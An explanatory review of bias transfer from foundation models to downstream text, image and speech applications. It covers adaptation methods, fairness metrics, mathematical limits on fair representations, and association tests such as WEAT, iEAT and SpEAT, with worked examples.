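# Transfer of Bias from Foundation Models to Downstream Applications in Text, Image and Speech

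## What bias transfer means and how it is measured

Bias transfer occurs when a social bias in a foundation model causes a bias in an application built on it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term foundation model for any model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. Early examples include BERT, which works on text, and CLIP, which matches images with captions, and developers have built similar models for speech. Because many products are built on a few such models, a defect in one model could in principle reach every product that uses it. Researchers disagree about how often this happens, partly because they have measured different things under the same name.

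### From pre-training to application

RoBERTa, a 2019 text model in the same family as BERT, learned by guessing hidden words in a large body of text. It can guess the missing word in "the nurse finished ___ shift" better if it has learned which pronouns usually go with nurses. Training therefore stores the text's regularities, including social ones, in the weights, the 125 million numbers that determine how RoBERTa turns a sentence into a representation (a list of numbers that encodes it).

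Without adaptation, RoBERTa only predicts missing words. A recruitment firm that wanted it to identify a person's occupation from an online biography would have to adapt it, and the methods for doing so differ greatly in how much of the original model they change.

In full fine-tuning, the firm adds an output layer for the occupations and trains all the weights on labelled biographies. Training only the new layer takes less computation and leaves the pre-trained model's representations unchanged. A speech developer might likewise train a small emotion classifier on the output of a frozen speech model.

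Small trainable add-ons lie in between. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed a widely used one. Where a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W₀, the method leaves W₀ unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes W₀x + BAx. If W₀ is 1,000 by 1,000, B is 1,000 by 4 and A is 4 by 1,000, the firm trains 8,000 numbers instead of a million. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model, and subtracting BA later restores it.

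Prompting leaves the model's weights unchanged. The developer writes an instruction, sometimes with a few worked examples. Prompting without examples is called zero-shot use. CLIP can label pictures zero-shot. The developer supplies captions such as "a photo of a nurse" and "a photo of a surgeon", and the system picks the caption whose representation is closest to the picture's.

For the trained routes on text, Hu and colleagues give the counts for the smaller version of RoBERTa:

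| Route | Numbers the developer trains | Original weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 125.0 million | Potentially all |
| Bias terms only | 0.1 million | About 0.1% |
| Adapter layers | 0.3 or 0.9 million | None |
| LoRA | 0.3 million | None (separate correction) |
| New layer on a frozen model | The new layer only | None |
| Prompting, including zero-shot use | None | None |

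("Bias terms" are constants that a layer adds to its output and are unrelated to social bias.) The proportions are similar in newer models. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026), the add-ons for Gemma-2-9B, which has about nine billion weights, made up 0.048% to 0.387% of the total.

Full fine-tuning allows every weight to change, but many may not. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public language models before and after such training. Training on example answers left 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, left 68.5% to 96.0% unchanged. The share of changed weights is a crude guide to how much of the old behaviour remains. The researchers counted a weight that moved by slightly more than 0.00001 the same as one that moved much further,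 and a prompt can alter a model's answers a great deal without changing any weights.

### Upstream and downstream bias

Upstream bias is bias that researchers measure in the pre-trained model, before the firm adapts it. Downstream bias is bias in how the adapted model performs its task. Many papers call these intrinsic and extrinsic bias. An upstream test of RoBERTa might compare the probabilities it gives to "he" and "she" in "___ is a surgeon". A downstream test would compare how often the finished classifier recognises male and female surgeons from their biographies.

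Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025), in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, distinguish intrinsic and extrinsic bias from implicit and explicit bias. The first pair describes whether a bias is in a model's representations or its outputs, and the second describes how openly it shows. Intrinsic and extrinsic bias are harder to tell apart in commercial models, because outsiders usually cannot inspect the representations. Abramski and colleagues instead estimate intrinsic bias from a model's answers to word-association prompts, though a sceptic could fairly call this a downstream measurement on an artificial task.

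Image research sometimes distinguishes upstream from downstream bias differently. *From Global to Local* (Ramos, Hirota and colleagues, 2025) counts a bias in a CLIP-based system as downstream only if the developer has altered CLIP's representations to suit a task. Under that definition, zero-shot use of CLIP is still upstream, whereas studies of prompted language models usually count zero-shot answers as downstream. Papers that report "downstream bias" can therefore involve very different amounts of adaptation.

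### Association bias and performance gaps

The word *bias* covers two things. Association bias is a tendency to link a group with a trait, role or feeling, for instance women with nursing. A performance gap is a difference in how accurately a system works for different groups. Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) argue in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* that the two need not occur together.

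Their thought experiment has four groups, northerners, easterners, westerners and southerners, who share a language of seven words. Three are ordinary words, one negative, one positive and one neutral. The other four are the groups' names, which people use only as negative words about somebody else. Northerners say "eastern" this way, easterners "western", westerners "southern" and southerners "northern". Everybody uses the three ordinary words and one group name, each a quarter of the time.

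A sentiment classifier trained on this language will link all four names with negative feeling, which is association bias, but it will classify every group's writing equally well. If an engineer removes the link between "northern" and negativity, the classifier will become less accurate for southerners, because the word makes up a quarter of what they write and the classifier can no longer infer sentiment from it. Accuracy for northerners will not improve, because they never use the word.

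Correcting a bias about a group helps the system serve that group only if its members use the relevant words more often than outsiders do, or use them differently. Cabello and colleagues call this the in-group affinity assumption and cite several studies with evidence against it. For example, Democrats on Twitter mentioned the Republican party more often than Republicans did.

They also compared three gender association scores for thirteen real language models with how well each model's guesses at missing words matched those of women and of men, and found no consistent relation. RoBERTa-base was among the most biased models on one association score, but it had the smallest gap between men and women on one measure of performance and the second smallest on the other. With only thirteen models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.55 to pass the usual 5% significance test, so the comparison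 is better evidence against a strong link than against a weak one.

In speech research, "bias" often means a performance gap. Toussaint Hutiri and Ding (2022), in *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition*, use the word for systems that recognise female speakers and speakers of non-US nationalities less reliably. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Emo-bias*, use it for the difference in how well software recognises emotion in women's and men's voices, and found slightly better performance for women. Work on medical images mostly uses the word in the same way. Research on CLIP uses both meanings, and Ramos and colleagues measure each separately. A speech study that finds its performance gaps do not follow the pre-trained model may therefore not contradict a text study that finds stereotypes do.

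### From bias to harm

Writers on fairness usually divide the resulting harms into representational harms, in which a system demeans, stereotypes or erases a group, and allocational harms, in which it withholds something of value, such as a job interview or a loan. Bommasani and colleagues' example of a representational harm is translation software that defaults to male pronouns and so misgenders people.

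Association bias often leads to the first kind and performance gaps to the second, but not always. Poor recognition of African American English is a performance gap. In a voice assistant, it annoys and slights users, but if an employer uses the same software to transcribe job interviews, applicants can lose out on work. The effect also depends on the task. *Foundation models in brief* (2022) contrasts applications where weak handling of African American English would hurt Black users with one that describes plants, where it might not matter at all.

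*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) points out that a model may hold a social association and still answer from better evidence when it has some. The results in *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) are consistent with this. The researchers asked language models which of two workers a pronoun referred to, and measured how much more often a model chose an occupation when the pronoun was male than when it was female. For Llama 3 70B, prompted zero-shot, the average difference was 17.09 percentage points in sentences whose grammar left the answer open and 2.67 points in those whose grammar settled it.

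### The bias transfer hypothesis

The claim that social biases learned in pre-training carry over into harmful behaviour on a task is the bias transfer hypothesis, a name that comes from Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. It has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, the pre-trained model mostly determines the downstream harm. In the weak form, pre-training contributes something, and other causes may matter more. (Usage varies: Steed and colleagues introduce the "mostly determined" claim as a weaker version of their own hypothesis.)

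A rough formula helps to keep the forms apart. Write D for downstream bias, U for upstream bias and F for the bias in the data that the developer uses for fine-tuning:

D = aU + bF

The weak form requires only that a is greater than zero, while the strong form requires that aU accounts for most of D. Real systems may be more complicated, because the two sources can interact and the developer's other choices add further terms.

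Bommasani and colleagues gave the best-known argument for something like the strong form. They reasoned that the foundation model supplies most of an application's capability and that adaptation is generally meant to be light, so they expected the model's internal properties to "significantly" determine many of the harms that users experience. This was a prediction. The premise that adaptation is light fits prompting and small add-ons well but fits full fine-tuning less well, because thousands of labelled biographies can teach the model a good deal about surgeons that was not in the original model.

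### Measuring downstream bias

Most downstream measures are based on counts of a classifier's errors in each group. In this invented example, a hiring classifier sorts 2,000 applicants into those to interview and those to reject.

| | Qualified | Qualified and invited | Unqualified | Unqualified and invited | All invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 400 | 240 | 600 | 30 | 270 |
| Men | 400 | 320 | 600 | 60 | 380 |

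The true-positive rate is the share of qualified people whom the classifier invites. For women it is 240/400, or 0.60, and for men 320/400, or 0.80. Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives a true-positive-rate ratio of 0.75, where 1 would mean that the classifier invites qualified women and men at the same rate. Steed and colleagues use this ratio for an occupation classifier applied to biographies. Surgeons whose biographies used "he" were about 1.3 times as likely to get the right label as those whose biographies used "she", a ratio of roughly 0.77.

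Some researchers subtract the rates instead of dividing them, as in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026), which also uses biographies. In the hiring example, the difference is 0.20. The choice can matter because pairs of rates with the same difference can have different ratios. Rates of 0.75 and 0.95 differ by 0.20, and so do rates of 0.05 and 0.25, but the ratios are 0.79 and 0.20.

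The false-positive rate is the share of unqualified people whom the classifier invites. It is 30/600 for women and 60/600 for men, so the ratio is 0.5. A false positive benefits the applicant here, so the difference favors men. In other applications a false positive does harm. A filter for toxic comments produces one when it flags a harmless remark, and Steed and colleagues compare the rate for comments that mention a given identity, such as "gay", with the rate for all comments. A ratio above 1 means that the filter flags harmless comments more often when they mention that identity than it does overall.

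Measuring only accuracy would have hidden much of this disparity. The classifier is right about 81% of the women and 86% of the men, and the gap is only five points because it correctly rejects so many unqualified women.

Demographic parity sets the errors aside and requires only that the classifier invites each group at the same rate. Here it invites 27% of women and 38% of men, a ratio of 0.71, which falls short of the four-fifths rule, a common threshold of 0.8. The firm could reach parity by inviting another 110 unqualified women. Both rates would then be 38%, and qualified women would be no better off than before. Equalized odds, a stricter condition, requires equal true-positive and equal false-positive rates. (Ramos and colleagues use "demographic parity" for equal performance across groups, so the term needs checking in image research.)

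All of these ratios become unreliable in small groups. If the classifier invited six of only ten qualified women and eight of only ten qualified men, the true-positive-rate ratio would again be 0.75, but inviting one more woman would raise it to 0.875. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that auditors who compare a single figure with a fixed threshold will raise false alarms about small groups and miss real disparities in large ones, and recommends statistical tests that account for group size.

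### Correlation, size and cause

Once researchers have bias scores for both the pre-trained model and the application, they can check whether the scores are correlated. Suppose they score five occupations in each, measuring how many percentage points each occupation leans towards men (positive) or women (negative).

| Occupation | Upstream score | Downstream score |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | +40 | +20 |
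| Electrician | +30 | +15 |
| Accountant | +10 | +5 |
| Teacher | −20 | −10 |
| Nurse | −40 | −20 |

The correlation is exactly 1, even though the average size of the bias, ignoring signs, has fallen from 28 points to 14. A correlation coefficient measures only whether the scores keep the same relative spacing, and halving every score or adding a constant to all of them does not change that spacing. If the application also shifted every occupation 20 points towards men, the downstream scores would be +40, +35, +25, +10 and 0. The correlation would still be 1, although teaching would now lean towards men instead of women.

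Sivakumar and colleagues found a result similar to the one in the table. When they moved from the model's raw word probabilities to zero-shot prompting, the average bias of Llama 3 70B fell from 21.96% to 9.88%, while the correlation across occupations was 0.94 or higher for every model they tested. This could be called strong transfer because the pattern of bias survived almost intact, even though prompting reduced the size of Llama 3 70B's average bias by more than half.

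What researchers correlate also matters. Sivakumar and colleagues compare occupations within a model, which shows whether the same jobs stay skewed. Ramos and colleagues compare many versions of CLIP with the applications they trained on each, to see whether a more biased model yields a more biased product. A firm choosing between two models needs the second kind of comparison, because a high correlation across occupations within a model doesn't show which model would yield the less biased product.

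Neither kind establishes a cause. In the example of the five occupations, suppose the biographies used for fine-tuning contain exactly the downstream pattern (+20 for surgeons, +15 for electricians and so on). If a is 0 and b is 1 in the formula above, the application takes all its bias from the biographies and none from the pre-trained model. The upstream and downstream scores still correlate perfectly, because both result from the habits of the society that wrote both collections of text. Steed and colleagues raise this possibility for their own data, since Wikipedia and online biographies are likely to share assumptions about who does which job. Sivakumar and colleagues state that they claim only correlation, even though "transfer" can suggest more.

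To show that a bias has transferred, researchers need to change the upstream bias, keep the fine-tuning data and everything else fixed, and measure whether the downstream bias changes.

### Why the answer matters

If transfer is strong, the developer of a foundation model can protect every application built on it by repairing the model once. Strong transfer also makes an upstream audit (a bias test run before the application is known) informative about all of those applications. If transfer is weak, every customer has to test its own application, even if the model it bought had a clean audit. A firm that uses the model to build a hiring classifier, for example, would still have to test the classifier on its own applicants.

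The answer also affects who should correct the bias. Model developers usually cannot foresee what customers will build, and customers often cannot change the model. Bommasani and colleagues noted in 2021 that it is hard to divide responsibility between the two when harm occurs. The practical advice so far is mixed. Steed and colleagues, who studied fine-tuned classifiers, tell practitioners to concentrate on the quality of their own dataset. Sivakumar and colleagues, who studied prompting, where there may be no such dataset, want developers to correct the pre-trained model first.

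## Mathematical limits on guaranteeing fairness from a shared representation

To protect every customer at once, a developer would need to guarantee that any classifier built on the model's representations will be fair. If the model is frozen and the population stays the same, the developer can guarantee approximate demographic parity for every task. Equal error rates are harder to guarantee because they depend on the task, and neither guarantee holds after fine-tuning. The same mathematics applies to text, images and speech because a representation is a list of numbers in all three.

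### The total variation bound

Suppose a recruitment firm builds a yes/no classifier on a frozen text model. Let Z be the representation of an applicant's biography, and let W(z) and M(z) be the shares of women and of men whose biographies have the representation z. If the classifier sees only Z, it amounts to a list S of the representations that get a yes. The difference between the rates at which it invites men and women is

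gap = |Σ (M(z) − W(z))|, summed over every z in S.

To make the gap as large as possible, the firm would list every representation that is more common among men and no others. (Listing those more common among women gives the same gap in the other direction.) The result is the total variation distance between the two groups:

TV = ½ Σ |M(z) − W(z)|, summed over every z.

The factor of one half appears because each group's shares add up to 1, so the differences in men's favour add up to the same total as those in women's favour. The list contains only one of these two sets. No other list can produce a larger gap, so every classifier on Z satisfies gap ≤ TV.

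In this invented example, Z has only four possible values.

| Representation | Share of women | Share of men | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.25 | +0.05 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.15 | +0.05 |

The absolute differences add up to 0.20, so the distance is half that, 0.10. A classifier that accepts C and D invites 30% of women and 40% of men, a gap of 10 percentage points, which equals the bound. One that accepts A and C invites 60% of each group, so it has no gap.

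A biased representation therefore permits unfair classifiers but does not make them inevitable. The distance sets an upper limit on one kind of downstream bias, and the customer's training data and choices determine how close the classifier comes to that limit. If an encoder reveals everyone's group, the distance is 1 and the limit is useless, though a classifier may still ignore the group information. Experimenters have recovered demographic information from real encoders.

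A small distance also does not ensure a good ratio between the groups' invitation rates. A classifier that accepts only D invites 10% of women and 15% of men. The gap is 0.05, but the ratio is 0.67, well below the four-fifths threshold. McNamara, Ong and Williamson proved a separate bound for the ratio in *Provably Fair Representations* (2017), which depends on the single representation that most strongly indicates one group.

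### Guarantees for tasks the developer cannot foresee

McNamara and colleagues considered a credit bureau that prepares data, a bank that sees only the prepared version, and a regulator that checks the bureau's work. They showed that the bureau can calculate the ceiling from how accurately people's groups can be guessed from Z. In the example, the best strategy is to guess "man" for C and D. This misclassifies 30% of women and 60% of men, an average of 45%, so the ceiling is 1 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.10. The bureau does not need to know what the bank will predict or who repaid past loans.

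Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, used the same link to train an encoder. A second network, the adversary, is trained to predict the group from the representation Z, and the encoder is penalised when those predictions are accurate. Any unfair classifier could be used to predict the group fairly well, so if the best possible adversary does badly, every classifier that uses Z must be close to parity. An adversary weaker than the best possible one makes the representation look fairer than it is.

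For equalized odds, the adversary also needs the task's labels, so the proof covers only that task. Madras and colleagues tested their encoder on new tasks as well. They trained it on the records of more than 60,000 patients to hide whether each patient was over 70, froze it, and then trained ordinary classifiers to predict ten types of insurance claim. Their encoder gave a smaller equalized-odds gap than four alternatives on seven of the ten. They also tested an encoder taken from a classifier trained to be fair on the original task. On average, it was about as fair on the new tasks as an encoder trained without regard to fairness, so making one application fair did not make its underlying representation fair.

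A representation with a distance of zero can still allow the worst possible error rates. Suppose Z is "high" for half of each group and "low" for the other half. If the qualified women are exactly those with "high" and the qualified men exactly those with "low", a classifier that accepts "high" satisfies demographic parity but accepts every qualified woman and no qualified man.

Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021), in *Fair Representation*, ruled out such cases by also requiring Z to predict the label well. (In the example it does not, because with equal numbers of women and men, half of the qualified people have each value of Z.) Let α be the distance between the two groups, and let β be 1 minus the distance between people with positive and negative labels. Shen and colleagues proved that seven measures of unfairness are each at most a constant times the larger of α and β. These include the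 parity gap, the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates, and three measures of whether scores mean the same thing for both groups.

The developer does not need to know the task in advance, but the guarantee is useful only for tasks on which Z is predictive. Shen and colleagues consider this a minor limitation because a classifier that cannot be accurate is unlikely to be deployed. That seems optimistic, since a firm that tests its classifier poorly may deploy it without knowing it is inaccurate.

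These proofs assume the true distributions are known, but a developer has only a sample. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, found that ceilings estimated on training data often did not hold on new data. Their method releases a representation only if a statistical test on held-out data puts the worst gap below a chosen limit. On two census datasets and one health dataset, it stayed within the limit in at least 90% of training runs, as intended. The six earlier methods they tested either exceeded the limit more often or predicted less accurately. The guarantee still assumes the best possible adversary and a population that does not change.

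### The cost in accuracy

A developer could reach a distance of zero between groups by assigning representations at random, as *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations* (2020) notes, but those representations would be useless to customers. In *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, Zhao and Gordon (2019) calculated the minimum loss of accuracy that parity requires.

Suppose a classifier accepts the same share r of each of two groups, whose qualified shares are q₁ and q₂. Its error rate is at least |r − q₁| in the first group and |r − q₂| in the second, because it must wrongly accept or reject at least that share of each group. The two error rates therefore add up to at least |q₁ − q₂| for any r. If the groups' distributions in the representation still differ, this lower bound falls to |q₁ − q₂| − TV, where TV is the total variation distance between them.

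In the US census data that Zhao and Gordon used, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned at least $50,000. Under exact parity, the error rates for men and women must therefore add up to at least 19.7 points. The actual cost of getting close to parity was modest at first:

| Training | Overall error | Parity gap | Difference in error rates between men and women |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 15.7% | 18.9 points | 11.5 points |
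| Adversary, moderate weight | 16.6% | 3.2 points | 10.6 points |
| Adversary, heavy weight | 20.1% | 2.8 points | 11.2 points |

The moderate correction raised error rates only slightly, partly because the uncorrected rates already added up to 27.5 points, well above the minimum. But the correction barely changed the performance gap, so a developer who removes one kind of bias from a representation may leave the other almost intact.

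"Error" here means disagreement with the recorded labels. If past discrimination shaped those labels, as it may have in hiring records, some of the measured drop in accuracy may not mean the predictions are actually worse.

Removing group information from a representation Z loses the most information about the label when the group almost determines it. Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2023) proved in *Information-Theoretic Bounds on The Removal of Attribute-Specific Bias From Neural Networks* that the information Z carries about the label cannot exceed the information it carries about the group plus the uncertainty about the label that remains once the group is known. If the group completely determines the label, removing all information about the group from Z also removes all information about the label. They tested this extreme case by training a hair-colour classifier on photographs of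 faces that included no blond men or non-blond women. On a balanced test, six correction methods scored between 63.2% and 66.8%, compared with 66.1% without correction.

### What no representation can guarantee

Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) proved in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that a representation can guarantee demographic parity in every possible population only if it is useless, meaning that every classifier built on it gives everyone the same answer. Any other classifier must accept someone in one group and reject someone in the other. In a population that consists only of people like these two, the demographic parity gap is 1.

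That population is artificial, but ordinary changes can also break a guarantee. Suppose the recruitment firm advertises a second job. Among the women who apply, the shares with A, B, C and D are now 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and among the men they are 0.25 each. The classifier that accepts C and D invites 20% of women and 50% of men. This gap of 30 percentage points is three times the old ceiling, although neither the model nor the classifier has changed. The ceiling depends on the shares within each group, so it would stay the same if only the number of women or men applying changed.

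Part of a fairness guarantee can still hold if the population shifts by no more than a known amount. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) derives bounds on the parity gap under this condition. In one common type of shift, the gap may be most sensitive when a classifier gives positive predictions for about half of a group.

Equal error rates (equalized odds) are hard to guarantee across tasks even in a fixed population, because they compare equally qualified people across groups, and qualifications differ by job. Suppose 20% of women and 60% of men in an applicant pool are qualified electricians, while 40% of each group are qualified accountants. If a representation allows a perfect electrician classifier, someone could use that classifier to select accountants, and it would select 20% of women and 60% of men. Because accounting skills are equally common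 in both groups, equalized odds would require selecting equal shares of women and men. The classifier therefore violates equalized odds, however the two sets of skills overlap.

Lechner and colleagues proved the general version. For any two different tasks on the same population, if the two groups have different success rates on at least one task, no representation can both allow a perfect classifier for each task and guarantee that every classifier satisfies equalized odds on both. The theorem does not determine how large the violation must be when the best classifiers are good but not perfect.

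A fairness guarantee for a shared representation must cover every classifier that somebody could build on it, including a malicious one. A perfectly accurate classifier always satisfies equalized odds on its own task, so a customer who wants only accuracy may get a fair system even without that guarantee.

### Why both sets of results hold

McNamara and colleagues fix the population and the representation and let the task vary. Lechner and colleagues let the population vary as well, or require equal error rates on more than one task. They accept that a designer who knows the population can achieve demographic parity, but they doubt that designers often know it. This doubt seems justified for foundation models, since one speech model may serve a bank's callers in one country and a hospital's patients in another.

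Shen and colleagues describe their results, which show what a representation can achieve when the population does not shift, as a complement to the impossibility results. Proving that no representation can guarantee fairness across all tasks also does not rule out a guarantee for a particular task. A hospital that knows its patients and what it wants to predict can still seek one, but it then has to do work that the developer had hoped to do once for everybody.

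*Task-tailored Pre-processing* (2026) covers an intermediate case, in which a data distributor makes its data fairer for one model and customers train other models on it. The improvement is guaranteed to carry over to the customers' models only if it outweighs several terms, including how much the models differed in unfairness beforehand and how far their performance diverges.

### Why fine-tuning cancels the guarantee

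The total variation bound applies to the representation Z for which the developer calculated it. A customer who trains new layers on the frozen model cannot exceed the bound, because those layers take only Z as input, and processing Z cannot make the groups easier to tell apart.

Fine-tuning changes how the model encodes the original text, so the new representation can include details that the old one left out. If the developer had trained the model to ignore gendered pronouns, but using them improves predictions on the firm's data, the distance between the representations of women's and men's biographies could rise from 0.10 to nearly 1. The only remaining limit is the distance between the biographies themselves, which is close to 1 if nearly all contain a gendered pronoun.

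Small add-ons such as LoRA raise the same problem when they are inside the encoder, because they also change the representations. Prompting changes the text that the model encodes, so the developer would have to measure the distance again with the prompt included.

An application can be fair without the guarantee, and fine-tuning on suitable data may even narrow the gap. For *AI Supply Chains* (2025), researchers trained upstream models with different types and strengths of fairness constraint, then fine-tuned them in various ways. The resulting fairness gaps covered overlapping ranges, so some choice of fine-tuning could undo the upstream constraint. When the researchers considered several criteria together, however, the constraint still imposed additional trade-offs on the fine-tuned models.

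## Association tests of pre-trained text, image and speech models

Association tests measure which social associations real representations contain, complementing proofs about what a classifier could do with representations. They are based on the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which the psychologist Anthony Greenwald and colleagues published in 1998. In the IAT, a participant uses two keys to sort words or pictures as quickly as possible. In one round, flowers and pleasant words share one key, while insects and unpleasant words share the other. In another round, flowers and insects swap keys. Most people are faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words, and psychologists treat the difference in speed as a measure of the association. Other versions replace flowers and insects with social groups.

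### Words

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016; published in *Science* in 2017) adapted the test to word embeddings, an older kind of text model that stores one fixed list of numbers for each word. Its Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) replaces reaction time with the cosine of the angle between two words' lists. The cosine is close to 1 when the model represents the words as similar and close to 0 when it represents them as unrelated.

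The test needs two sets of target words, X and Y (such as male and female names), and two sets of attribute words, A and B (such as career and family words). The score of a target word w is

s(w) = average cosine of w with the words in A − average cosine of w with the words in B.

The effect size d compares the two sets of targets:

d = (average s in X − average s in Y) / standard deviation of s across all the targets.

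Here is an invented example with three names in each set.

| Name | Similarity to career words | Similarity to family words | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0.30 | 0.20 | +0.10 |
| Paul | 0.28 | 0.22 | +0.06 |
| Mike | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.01 |
| Amy | 0.25 | 0.24 | +0.01 |
| Joan | 0.21 | 0.27 | −0.06 |
| Lisa | 0.19 | 0.29 | −0.10 |

The male names average +0.05 and the female names −0.05, a difference of 0.10. The standard deviation of the six scores is 0.074, so d is 1.35. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

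*The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) notes that a large d can still be an accident of how the model arranges its words. WEAT therefore includes a permutation test. The researcher divides the six names into two groups of three in all 20 possible ways and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the observed one. Here that happens twice, with the original division and with the one that swaps Mike and Amy. The p-value is 2/20, or 0.10, so this "large" effect would fail the usual 5% test. Eight names in each set would give 12,870 divisions and allow much smaller p-values.

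Caliskan and colleagues ran the test on GloVe, a word embedding trained on 840 billion words of web text, and found every human bias they tested for. GloVe linked flowers more than insects with pleasantness, and European-American names more than African-American names with pleasantness. It also linked male names with careers and female names with family (d = 1.81), and male words with science and female words with the arts (d = 1.24). The researchers repeated the tests on another embedding, word2vec, and again found large, significant effects in all of them.

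The career and family test gave an effect size of 0.72 in people, less than half of GloVe's, but the two are not directly comparable because the human figure is based on variation among people and WEAT's on variation among words. WEAT's d also cannot exceed 2, because a wider gap between the two sets of words increases the standard deviation that the gap is divided by.

Some of the associations were accurate. Across 50 occupations, the strength of an occupation's association with women correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of US workers in that occupation who were women. A WEAT score therefore doesn't separate prejudice from a correct statistic, though a hiring tool could do harm with either. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) similarly argues that WEAT mixes explicit and implicit bias in a single number.

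Test results also depend on the choice of words. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) used much longer lists of emotional words from a psychological dictionary. It reproduced the result for European-American and African-American names, but found no clear difference between male and female names in how positive their associations were.

Caliskan and colleagues also described how such a bias could affect an application. Suppose a program rates film reviews by adding up how pleasant each word's associations are. Replacing a European-American actor's name with an African-American one would lower the rating of an otherwise identical review. The researchers called this program a "straw-man". A classifier trained on real reviews could learn that actors' names are weak evidence of whether the reviewer liked the film.

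### Pictures

Models such as BERT complicated the method because they represent the same word differently in different sentences. Some researchers placed each word in a bland sentence such as "This is a ___" and used the representation of the whole sentence. Others took the representation of the word alone, or averaged it over many random sentences.

*Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases* (Steed and Caliskan, 2020) introduced the Image Embedding Association Test (iEAT), which keeps WEAT's formulas but replaces the words with photographs. Pictures of men, fathers and sons represented "male". The pleasant images included a sunset, and the unpleasant ones included a morgue. Where the human test had used pictures, Steed and Caliskan mostly reused them, which left several groups with fewer than ten images.

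They tested two models from 2020. iGPT learned by predicting the next pixel of an image, and SimCLRv2 by matching altered copies of the same photograph. Both trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million web images, without using its labels. These are some of the effect sizes, with an asterisk where the p-value was below 0.10, the threshold that Steed and Caliskan used:

| Association | iGPT | SimCLRv2 |
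|---|---|---|
| Flowers more pleasant than insects | 0.34* | 1.69* |
| Men with careers, women with family | 0.62* | 0.74* |
| Men with science, women with liberal arts | 0.44* | −0.10 |
| White people with tools, Black people with weapons | 0.86* | 1.38* |
| Light skin more pleasant than dark | 1.26* | −0.19 |
| Thin people more pleasant than fat | 1.67* | −0.30 |
| White people more pleasant than Black | −0.62 | −0.57 |

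Eight of the 15 human biases appeared in at least one model. The seven that did not included attitudes to age, disability, sexuality and religion. At the lenient significance threshold of 0.10, 30 tests (15 on each model) would produce about three false positives by chance, but Steed and Caliskan found 13 significant results. They also shuffled the flower and insect images at random 1,000 times, and 10.3% of the shuffles passed the threshold, close to the 10% expected by chance.

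Steed and Caliskan blamed the missing biases on the small numbers of images. That can only be part of the explanation, since six images per group were enough to detect the association between Black people and weapons. The choice of images also made a difference. The last row of the table comes from six images of each race. When they used 40 of each from a web search, with the same pleasant and unpleasant pictures, iGPT's score rose from −0.62 to +1.16. An auditor who ran only the smaller test would have reported no bias against Black people.

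The measured bias also depends on which layer supplies the representation. Steed and Caliskan used a middle layer of iGPT because simple classifiers work best on it. The final layer, which the model uses to predict pixels, showed very little significant bias. They also gave iGPT ten artificial portraits cropped below the neck and had it fill in the rest. Of the completions for women, 52.5% showed a bikini or low-cut top. For men, 42.5% showed a suit or other career clothing, and 7.5% showed a bare chest or low-cut top. The demonstration was small, with 40 completions for each sex, but iGPT produced stereotyped images even though tests of its final layer had found very little significant bias.

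### Voices

*Pre-trained Speech Processing Models Contain Human-Like Biases* (Slaughter, Greenberg and colleagues, 2023) used recordings in place of words. Its Speech Embedding Association Test (SpEAT) tests for bias based on how people sound. In five of the six comparisons, both groups read the same text. The sixth compared European-American and African-American speakers in interviews, and the researchers checked that neither group's words were consistently more positive.

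Each group had about 60 recordings. For pleasantness, the researchers used 120 recordings of six actors reading neutral sentences with different emotions. They chose the 60 that listeners had rated most positive and the 60 rated most negative. A speech model produces a list of numbers for every short slice of sound at every layer, so the researchers averaged these lists over time and summed them across layers.

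They tested 16 models from four families: wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, WavLM and Whisper. At least 14 of the 16 linked each of these groups with positive feeling more than its counterpart:

- young speakers, compared with old ones
- US speakers, compared with Korean-accented ones
- women, compared with men
- European-American speakers, compared with African-American ones
- speakers without a disability, compared with speakers who had dysarthria, a condition in which muscle weakness affects speech

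Human listeners prefer real voices to synthetic ones, but only six of the models showed that bias. Slaughter and colleagues suspect that the training recordings contained little synthetic speech. Their results did not generalize to British English when they compared young with old speakers and British with Spanish accents, though the age test had only 12 speakers in each group.

### From speech representations to emotion recognition

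Slaughter and colleagues then adapted each of the 16 models to rate how positive a speaker sounds, and applied the adapted models to the recordings from the six comparisons. The word and image studies had not included such a step. In 66 of the 96 cases (69%), the group that the pre-trained model favoured on SpEAT also received the more positive ratings.

The researchers froze the pre-trained models, extracted their representations and trained only a small add-on to produce a rating. The add-on took a weighted average of the layers, averaged over time and applied two linear steps. The result therefore applies to frozen speech models and may not hold after full fine-tuning.

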